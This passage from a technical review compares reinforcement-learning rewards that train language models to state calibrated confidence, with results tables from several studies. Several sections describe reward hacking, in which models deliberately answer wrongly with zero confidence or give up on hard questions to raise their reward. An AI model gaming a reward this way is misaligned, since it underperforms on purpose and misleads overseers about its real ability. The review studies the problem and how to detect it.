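The bracket is the rate at which the expected penalty changes as the model moves its stated confidence away from p. The penalty is at its minimum there, so the bracket is zero. This leaves a simple condition:

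S₁(p) − S₀(p) ≤ λ for every p

(The printed proof has sign errors in W and W′, but its final condition is right.)

For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough, and no smaller bonus works. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the bonus stays at 1 and the Brier penalty is multiplied by anything above 1, deliberately wrong answers get more reward than honest ones on some questions. With a multiplier of 2, this happens on average whenever p is below 0.5.

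The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, with penalties of −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The difference is now ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed bonus can always offset it. With a bonus of 1, the honest reward is 0 at p = 0, falls until p is about 0.27, and stays below 0 until p is about 0.65. When p is lower than that, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0.

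The logarithm causes trouble only because it falls without limit near 0. If the software keeps every confidence above some small minimum, the difference is limited, and a large enough bonus will outweigh it. Tan and colleagues achieve the same effect by multiplying the logarithmic term by 1/ln 202, or about a fifth, and leaving the bonus at 1.

### Do models find the loophole?

Damani and colleagues first tested the two scoring rules on a toy task. Each problem has five options with hidden probabilities, and the model sees between zero and five random draws. It then predicts the next draw and states a confidence. The instructions allow it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it is "really unsure". Since −1 is never correct, the model can exploit the loophole by giving this answer.

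They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such problems. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00, because its answers were always wrong and its stated confidence was always zero.

On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward did not cause a collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier version, and ECE was 0.07, against 0.03. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether a model exploits the loophole depends on the data and model size. The test may also have been too easy to reveal selective cheating, because its questions kept all the paragraphs needed to answer, while many training questions were missing key paragraphs.

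Tan and colleagues did find the loophole in use on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model, and measured its accuracy by question difficulty. They used a modified HotpotQA, in which some source paragraphs are missing, and two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
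|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 31% | 40% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness minus 2 × Brier | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Correctness plus reduced logarithmic | 31% | 43% | 63% | 21% | 65% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results mostly fit the theory. Rewards that satisfy the condition keep accuracy close to that of correctness-only training, while the others can reduce it severely. On modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions but by more than half on hard ones, possibly because the model stopped attempting questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training with rewards like this one, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

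The theory doesn't predict when a model will find the loophole, though. On hard BigMath problems, the model was right only about a third of the time, so giving up would have scored well under the logarithmic reward. Yet it mostly kept trying to solve them. Tan and colleagues don't explain why.

Selective cheating could also be hard to notice, because a model's overall accuracy might still rise if it improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones. Checking accuracy separately by difficulty, as Tan and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution with any reward that includes confidence.

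### Training the confidence without touching the answer

A reward for calibration alone is safe if the model can't change its answer to earn it. Damani and colleagues tested this with two versions of an experiment. Both started from their correctness-only model, which was 63.0% accurate on HotpotQA, and used only the Brier score as the reward.

When one version used a Brier score reward to train the whole response, the model soon learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and accuracy fell to zero. SaySelf's reward is 1 minus twice the same Brier score, so it has the same best strategy.

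In the other version, training adjusted only the written analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was low, at 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidences hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have scored by stating 0.62 every time. RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.69 on the same test.

Damani and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training only for correctness may have left the model with too little variety in its outputs to learn from, or learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other.

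*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) got much better results without training the answers. (Other papers often cite it as Stangel and colleagues, after the first author of an earlier version.) The model writes an answer, which the software then treats as fixed. In a separate step, the model writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and training adjusts only that step.

The reward is ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, with c rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The expected reward is

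p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

Its slope is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so this is the maximum. As with SaySelf's reward, an honest model still earns the most reward when its answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, but here it cannot act on that.

Since ln 0 is undefined, Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip confidences to between 0.001 and 0.999. On an 11-point scale, this affects only 0 and 10. The clipping they describe prevents ln 0 for a wrong answer with full confidence, although their printed formula doesn't. Before rescaling, such an answer would earn ln 0.001, about −6.9. They rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the best confidence, and give −3 for a response in the wrong format.

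They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| After training | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |
| Separate classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |

So leaving the answer alone can still produce informative confidences. The weak AUROC in the experiment by Damani and colleagues may be due more to its starting point, though the two teams used different models and questions.

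The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it changed little, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained three other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. These models' ECE ended between 0.09 and 0.15, well above Llama's.

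### What a good formula can't guarantee

The theorem describes the best strategy, not how easily a model learns it. Under RLCR, raising an answer's chance of being right from 0 to 0.1 increases the expected reward for a model that states its confidence honestly by only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under correctness-only training. The incentive to improve on very hard questions is therefore weak.

This might explain why, in Tan and colleagues' DeepMath results, RLCR's reward gave accuracies one to two percentage points below correctness-only training at every level of difficulty. Another reward they tested satisfies the theorem's condition but gives even less reward for improvement at low p, and it did much worse. Its accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33%, compared with 53% for correctness-only training.

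In practice, p is the chance that the checking program accepts an answer, which may differ from the chance that the answer is true. If the checker requires an exact match, a model can learn to state low confidence in correct answers whose wording might not match the reference answer. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, partly because checker errors could make training unstable.

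None of these rewards scores the content of the rationale. Suppose two responses to the Howard Centre question both give the wrong answer, 1903, with confidence 0.6. One expresses doubt about the town, which is the source of the error, and the other expresses doubt about Letchworth's founding date. RLCR gives both −0.36, and SaySelf's reward gives both 0.28.

Damani and colleagues add a format reward that requires an analysis section between the answer and the confidence, but it doesn't depend on whether the analysis is accurate. Training still affects the section's wording, because it makes all the text in a high-scoring response more likely. If a useful doubt leads to a better confidence, the model will tend to express that doubt more often. But an irrelevant phrase that happens to come before a good confidence can also become more common.

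Later work has mostly added more numbers to this kind of reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the RLCR formula for the final confidence and also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning. Scoring the rationale itself would require something to compare it with, such as the model's answer distribution.

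## How much does reinforcement learning improve the confidence?

In most experiments so far, a confidence reward removes much of a model's overconfidence on questions like those it trained on. It does less to help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and the model's confidence can still be far off on unfamiliar subjects. Most of the evidence comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

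### SaySelf before and after reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues compared SaySelf with six other ways of getting a confidence from Mistral 7B. Three needed no training: asking for a score from 1 to 10, asking the model whether its answer was correct, and counting how often sampled answers agreed. The other three fine-tuned the model on "sure" and "unsure" labels, on the agreement among its samples, or on its accuracy over groups of similar questions.

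SaySelf had the lowest reported error and the highest AUROC on all six test sets. AUROC is the better measure because the error formula printed in the paper can favour overconfident models.

To measure what reinforcement learning added, the team also tested the model after supervised fine-tuning alone. Each cell below gives the result before and after reinforcement learning. Both training stages used only HotpotQA questions, so the other five datasets were new to the model.

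| Test set | Reported error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.370 → 0.356 | 0.652 → 0.716 | 37.1% → 35.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.389 → 0.337 | 0.568 → 0.611 | 46.7% → 53.5% |
| StrategyQA (true/false, several steps) | 0.395 → 0.391 | 0.591 → 0.607 | 53.4% → 59.6% |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.390 → 0.370 | 0.580 → 0.648 | 55.2% → 53.9% |
| HaluEval | 0.280 → 0.266 | 0.593 → 0.732 | 85.3% → 84.3% |
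| ParaRel (reworded facts) | 0.363 → 0.327 | 0.600 → 0.682 | 62.0% → 63.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised AUROC on every test set, by about 0.07 on average. On HotpotQA, correct answers received higher confidence than wrong ones in about 72% of pairs, up from 65%. Much of SaySelf's lead over simpler methods comes from this stage. Without it, at least one of the six alternatives had a higher AUROC than SaySelf on three of the test sets. On HotpotQA, for example, asking the model whether its answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.664, compared with about 0.65 for SaySelf.

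The choice of reward made a large difference. With the linear reward that Xu and colleagues rejected, AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51 on all six sets, no better than guessing. One would expect this from a model that states nearly the same confidence every time.

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point on four datasets and rose by six or seven points on TruthfulQA and StrategyQA. The paper doesn't explain those gains. They may come partly from changes in wording, because SaySelf's reward gives no bonus for correct answers and the checker counts any response that contains the reference answer as correct.

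Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B with three of the test sets. SaySelf again had the lowest reported errors: 0.330 on HotpotQA, 0.384 on FEVER and 0.243 on HaluEval. But under the printed formula, a model with the same accuracy that always stated full confidence would get 0.388 on FEVER and 0.145 on HaluEval. SaySelf was also less accurate than the original model with prompting, by 4.8 points on HotpotQA, 1.6 on FEVER and 3.3 on HaluEval. They give no AUROC for Llama and did not test SaySelf on it without reinforcement learning, so this replication adds little evidence about how much reinforcement learning helps.

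### RLCR against correctness-only training

Damani and colleagues tested this more directly by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 20,000 HotpotQA questions, one with a reward for correctness only and one with the RLCR reward.

Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model could answer some questions only from memory or by guessing. During training, the model wrote 32 responses to each question.

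The correctness-only model wasn't trained to state a confidence, so the team added a request for one, as a number from 0 to 100, to the end of its response. They also trained a separate classifier, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were correct.

The HotpotQA results below come from 1,000 test questions with both paragraphs present. The "other" columns average six datasets that neither model trained on.

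| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Other accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

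RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower, well within each model's margin of error of about three points.

The correctness-only model was nearly always certain. Its ECE of 0.37 is what a model would get if it always stated full confidence and was right 63% of the time. Much of RLCR's improvement comes from removing this blanket overconfidence. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.24, without knowing which of its answers were right. That accounts for about 0.13 of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Only about 0.03 comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

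The classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with AUROC scores within each other's margins of error. RLCR had a clearer advantage in AUROC on the other datasets, at 0.68 against 0.58. It also needs only one model, while the classifier has to run alongside the model that answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalise better because the same model answers the question and judges the answer, so it can reuse what it computed while answering.

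### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

The average ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.21, but the results on individual datasets are less impressive. The last column below gives the calculated ECE of a model that matches RLCR's accuracy on each dataset but always states a confidence of 0.62, which is RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, always 0.62 |
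|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

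Measured by ECE alone, RLCR is only slightly better on these datasets than a model that always states the same moderate confidence. Unlike that model, RLCR gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones within most datasets, as the AUROC column shows.

RLCR's confidence changes too little between easy and hard datasets. Its average confidence was an estimated 46% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 12%, and 61% on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 91%. These estimates assume that nearly all of the calibration error on each dataset is in one direction. The correctness-only model's confidence matched its accuracy much better than RLCR's did on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was nearly always certain and the questions were easy. Damani and colleagues call that match a spurious correlation.

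### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

For maths, the team trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. They also trained a version that started with the warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's written analyses. In the table below, the maths columns are averages over three test sets, and the "other" columns are averages over five test sets on other subjects.

| Training | Maths accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
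|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a line added to the prompt | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Without the warm-up, RLCR matched the classifier's ECE on maths but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC). With the warm-up, it matched the classifier's AUROC and had the lowest ECE in both groups of tests, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

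Damani and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. They added a line to the prompt telling it not to do this on non-maths questions, and accuracy rose to 49.8%.

So the model had forgotten less than the first result suggested. But the researchers wrote the extra line after seeing how the model failed on these test sets, and a user with a new kind of question may not know what warning to write.

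The fix also reduced the warm-up's advantage in calibration. On other subjects, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, close to the 0.60 of plain RLCR. It may be easy for the model to give low confidence to an answer with a stray number in the answer field, in which case some of the original advantage came from the bug.

### Confidences that add up to more than 1

Suppose a model answers the Howard Centre question three times and states 0.6 confidence in 1903, 0.5 in 1920 and 0.3 in 1841 (invented numbers). The confidences add up to 1.4, but at most one of the dates is right, so at least one confidence must be too high. We can tell this without knowing the correct date.

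Damani and colleagues checked for this problem by sampling several responses to each question, averaging the confidence for each distinct answer and adding up the averages. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals were close to 1. On other datasets they were often higher, though not as high as the correctness-only model's.

The reward scores each response separately, so it never directly compares the model's confidence in 1903 with its confidence in 1920. Perfectly accurate confidences would add up correctly anyway, but the trained model's confidences are not yet that accurate on unfamiliar questions.

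Random variation in the confidence doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the team fixed an answer and had the model write several analyses of it, the confidences were usually similar. Averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly.

The confidences are still useful for choosing between answers. Across seven datasets, a vote weighted by stated confidence was more accurate on average than a simple majority vote.

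### A training target made from sampled answers

RLCR compares each confidence with a single outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This makes the signal noisy for an answer with, say, a 60% chance of being right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the outcome with a probability estimated from the model's answer distribution.

First, the model answers each question several times, and software converts the answers into vectors that represent their meaning. It then builds a matrix of the similarities between answers and computes the entropy

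H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, scaled to add up to 1. If all the answers mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1 and H is 0. H rises as the answers spread out. For the invented Howard Centre distribution of 60, 35 and 5 responses, suppose answers with the same date count as identical and answers with different dates as completely unlike. The eigenvalues are then 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and H is 0.82.

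Entropy is not a probability, so the second step converts it into one:

u = 1 / (1 + e^−(AH + B))

Here u is the estimated chance that the model's answer is wrong. Jenane and colleagues fit A and B on a separate set of questions for which they know whether the model was right. With A = 2 and B = −2, for example, an entropy of 0.82 gives u = 0.41.

In the third step, the model receives the question and one fixed answer. It writes a sentence or two on why the answer might be right or wrong, then states its uncertainty v, the chance that the answer is wrong. The reward is

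1 − max(0.05, |v − u|)

If the target is 0.41, the model receives a reward of 0.95 for stating 0.40 and 0.51 for stating 0.90. Scoring the absolute difference from a right-or-wrong outcome would push the model towards stating 0 or 1, but here the target is itself a probability, so the model does best by matching it. The reward does not depend on what the written reflection contains.

Every answer to a question has the same target, whether the answer is 1903 or 1841. That may not matter much in these tests, because the team generated the answers at a low temperature, which usually produces the model's most common answer.

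Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. For comparison, they trained a second copy with a Brier reward, which scores the stated confidence against whether the answer was right. Neither copy's training questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Factual questions, ECE | AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | AUROC |
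|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Untrained, reflection first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The two rewards separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The entropy-based reward had a much lower ECE, especially on GSM8K, so its advantage is in the overall level of the confidences.

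One model and one unfamiliar dataset are not enough to show that this level will usually be right on new subjects. The paper also doesn't report GSM8K accuracy or average confidence, which would help explain the gap. The Brier model differs from RLCR because its answers were fixed and it got no bonus for correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found with TriviaQA that right-or-wrong outcomes alone can teach good calibration on familiar questions, so the weaker result here may reflect how the comparison model was trained.

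### Why some models keep saying 0.9

Damani and colleagues repeated their HotpotQA experiment on two other models. On OLMo-2 7B, RLCR's ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model than Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR's ECE was 0.23, compared with 0.36. RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was within a point of that of correctness-only training for both models.

Both models had an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA, well below Qwen2.5-7B's 0.69. Qwen3's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. Strangely, its ECE was lower on the six unfamiliar datasets (0.17) than on the one it was trained on.

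Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, offer a possible explanation for why Qwen3's confidence is hard to change. Before any confidence training, they sampled responses to maths problems from Qwen3-8B and two other models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the confidences were concentrated at a few high values even for wrong answers.

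Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model actually writes. If Qwen3 almost never writes 0.3, it rarely finds out that 0.3 would have scored better. Wang and colleagues express this with a formula for how strongly training pushes the model towards each confidence value:

push towards value i = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is how often the model writes value i, uᵢ is that value's expected reward, and J is the average reward over all the values the model writes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.9 in 98% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 2%. With a Brier reward, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.007. If the model used both values equally often, the push would be 0.09, nearly 13 times as strong.

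The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the confidence label for each response is halfway between the share of correct answers and that response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, correct responses get 0.65 and wrong ones get 0.15. The training data contain each confidence value equally often. The model learns confidences from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it can learn to give wrong answers lower confidence without learning to repeat them.

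They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight maths sets and eight general ones:

| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Correctness only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

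Supervised fine-tuning alone matched RLCR's ECE on maths and beat it on general questions. But on general questions, it also left the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than before training. Adding RLCR reversed that decline and lowered ECE further. For this model, much of the calibration gain doesn't require reinforcement learning, but the improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects does seem to require it.

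Accuracy was nearly two points higher with CalibSFT and RLCR than with RLCR alone, on both maths and general questions. A warm-up therefore doesn't have to cause the accuracy loss that Damani and colleagues saw.

On Qwen3, as on Qwen2.5, RLCR without the warm-up produced confidence that barely changed with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths set than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also tested four other reinforcement methods, and CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all of them. Without CalibSFT, one of the four left ECE on general questions at 0.48, about the same as for the untrained model.

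### Larger models

Few of these experiments used larger models. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports better calibration on Qwen3-14B without reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on confidence labels from a probe of the model's internal activity lowered ECE from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on datasets outside the training data.

*CALIBER* tested reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Each model states one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compares the first confidence with the share of successful attempts at that question, and the second with whether this answer is right. Another term rewards correct answers.

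On maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter version's ECE was 52.5% lower than that of the best method that asks for a single confidence. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The 30-billion-parameter version also had the lowest ECE, but the paper describes its Brier score and AUROC only as competitive.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a reward that compares the stated confidence with the share of eight attempts that were correct. They report that this training improved both the accuracy and the calibration of the smaller models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters).

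Another experiment tested whether the confidence was good enough to act on. A 7-billion-parameter model tried each question first and passed it to the 32-billion-parameter model if its confidence was too low. After training that rewarded only correctness, the small model passed on 1% of the difficult maths problems, although it got only 57.6% of them right. With the confidence reward, it passed on 60%. The combined system solved 67.5%, compared with 69.0% for the large model alone.

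The savings were modest because the small model's attempts also cost something. On those problems, the combined system cost 6.7% less than using the large model for everything. On other, easier maths sets, it cost 21.5% less, but accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

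## Does writing the explanation make the confidence better?

Writing about its uncertainty seems to improve a model's stated confidence somewhat, but rewarding the confidence directly helps much more. Xu and colleagues found that stated confidence got worse when they left rationales out of SaySelf's training examples. Damani and colleagues also found that it got worse when they trained a model to write an analysis and then, after training, told it to skip that step.

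An explanation could also help regardless of its content. A language model does another round of computation for every token it writes, so even irrelevant text gives it more computation before it states its confidence.

### SaySelf without its rationales

Xu and colleagues repeated SaySelf's training on Mistral 7B without GPT-4's rationales, keeping the answers and the confidence labels. They also trained a version that used only the answers during supervised fine-tuning. In the table, arrows go from the full method to the version that omits only the rationales.

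| Test set | Reported error | AUROC | AUROC without rationales or labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.356 → 0.375 | 0.716 → 0.493 | 0.526 | 35.9% → 36.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.337 → 0.361 | 0.611 → 0.495 | 0.572 | 53.5% → 49.6% |
| StrategyQA | 0.391 → 0.394 | 0.607 → 0.457 | 0.574 | 59.6% → 42.2% |
| FEVER | 0.370 → 0.385 | 0.648 → 0.483 | 0.606 | 53.9% → 48.5% |
| HaluEval | 0.266 → 0.429 | 0.732 → 0.489 | 0.600 | 84.3% → 76.5% |
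| ParaRel | 0.327 → 0.473 | 0.682 → 0.485 | 0.582 | 63.2% → 57.1% |

Without rationales, the reported error rose slightly on four test sets and sharply on HaluEval and ParaRel. AUROC fell below 0.5 on all six, so the confidences were no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The AUROC result is odd. If the figures are right, teaching the model confidence labels without rationales was worse than teaching it no labels at all. The version with neither did better on every test set, averaging 0.58 against 0.48 for the version with labels only. Xu and colleagues don't comment on this.

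Perhaps the labels narrowed the range of numbers the model used. If a model learns to write 8 after almost every answer, its AUROC will be close to 0.5, and reinforcement learning will rarely have a different number to reward. A rationale might prevent this because the number could vary with the rationale's content. Two baselines in the same paper fit this idea. They were fine-tuned on confidence numbers alone, based on agreement among samples or on accuracy over similar questions, and had average AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.50. But a failed training run could produce similar AUROCs, and Xu and colleagues don't report how often each number appeared.

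The reported errors don't fit these AUROCs either. Suppose a model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, as an AUROC near 0.5 suggests. If its accuracy is p and its average confidence is c, the error formula printed in the paper gives

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c

This error always lies between p and 1 − p. On TruthfulQA, p is 0.496, so the error should be about 0.50 whatever confidence the model states, but the reported error is 0.361. The errors on FEVER and StrategyQA are also too low. An unusual pattern of confidences could explain this, but more likely the team computed the standard grouped ECE after all, or the AUROC figures are wrong.

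The sharp rise on HaluEval probably reflects underconfidence. The model got 76.5% of those questions right, so always stating full confidence would have given an error of only 0.235, with or without grouping. To reach 0.429 with uninformative confidences, it must have given low confidence to many correct answers.

Removing the rationales also lowered accuracy on five of the six test sets, including a 17-point drop on StrategyQA. This is surprising, because the model writes its answer before its rationale. Training on rationales may have changed how it answers. Rationales might also have inflated the measured accuracy, since the checker accepts any response that contains the reference answer, and a rationale often names several candidates. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the checker's input included the rationale.

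Even if all the figures are right, the experiment tests the effect of training on rationales, not the effect of writing them. GPT-4's rationales describe the model's competing answers and roughly how common they were, so training on them gives the model more information about its answer distribution than training on only a number from 1 to 10.

Training SaySelf as usual and then asking for the confidence score alone would test whether writing the rationale matters. A second experiment would be to train a copy with the rationales shuffled between questions. If that copy did equally well, the content of the rationales would not be the cause of the improvement.

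### RLCR without its analysis

Damani and colleagues asked a fully trained model to skip its explanation. They also asked their correctness-only model, which had not been trained to write an analysis, to write one before stating its confidence. They trained both models from Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. The last column shows averages across six datasets that neither model was trained on.

| Model | Writes analysis | HotpotQA accuracy | Tokens | Brier score | ECE | Other ECE |
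|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | no | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | no | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Skipping the analysis cut response length by more than half and raised RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's 0.37. About four fifths of RLCR's improvement in ECE remained without the analysis, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

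The analysis may matter more for telling right answers from wrong ones. Without it, RLCR's Brier score was 0.23, barely better than the 0.24 it would get by always stating its average accuracy. With the analysis, the score was 0.21. Some of that difference is due to better calibration, and Damani and colleagues give no AUROC for this test, so it is hard to say how much the analysis helps RLCR distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

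The RLCR model had written an analysis in every training response, so skipping it may have hurt partly because the format was unfamiliar. But practice at writing analyses may also have improved the confidence it gives without one. So the test doesn't show how well a model would do if it were trained without analyses from the start.

Damani and colleagues trained such a model only on their toy task of predicting random draws. It was well calibrated there, but the task requires little more than counting a few draws. Repeating the HotpotQA training without the analysis section would directly test whether writing the explanation makes the confidence better.

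### Training on the number alone

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' TriviaQA results show that a model can become well calibrated without writing a rationale, at least on questions like those in its training data.

Li and colleagues took a different route to the same end with ConfTuner. The model answers a question, and the software reads off the probability that it would write each possible confidence, such as 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%. The training loss is

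Σ qᵢ(y − i/N)²

where qᵢ is the probability of writing confidence level i, N is the highest level, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has an 80% chance of writing 90% and a 20% chance of writing 10%. The loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.65, and training lowers it by making the smaller number more likely. This is the average Brier score over everything the model might have written, so the method needs no repeated sampling and no confidence labels.

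The retrained SaySelf models described earlier were baselines for ConfTuner. On HotpotQA, the results were:

| Model | ECE: untrained | SaySelf | ConfTuner | AUROC: untrained | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.660 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.421 | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.718 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.103 | 0.520 | 0.648 | 0.791 |

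ConfTuner did better than SaySelf on every measure, with 2,000 training questions against SaySelf's 90,000. This doesn't show that rationales are useless, because the test may not have included any. As noted earlier, the printed prompts don't ask for them, and Li and colleagues list the same inference time, one minute, for both methods, which would be surprising if one of them were writing a rationale for every question. Even a fair test with rationales would not isolate their effect, because the methods also differ in how they train the confidence score.

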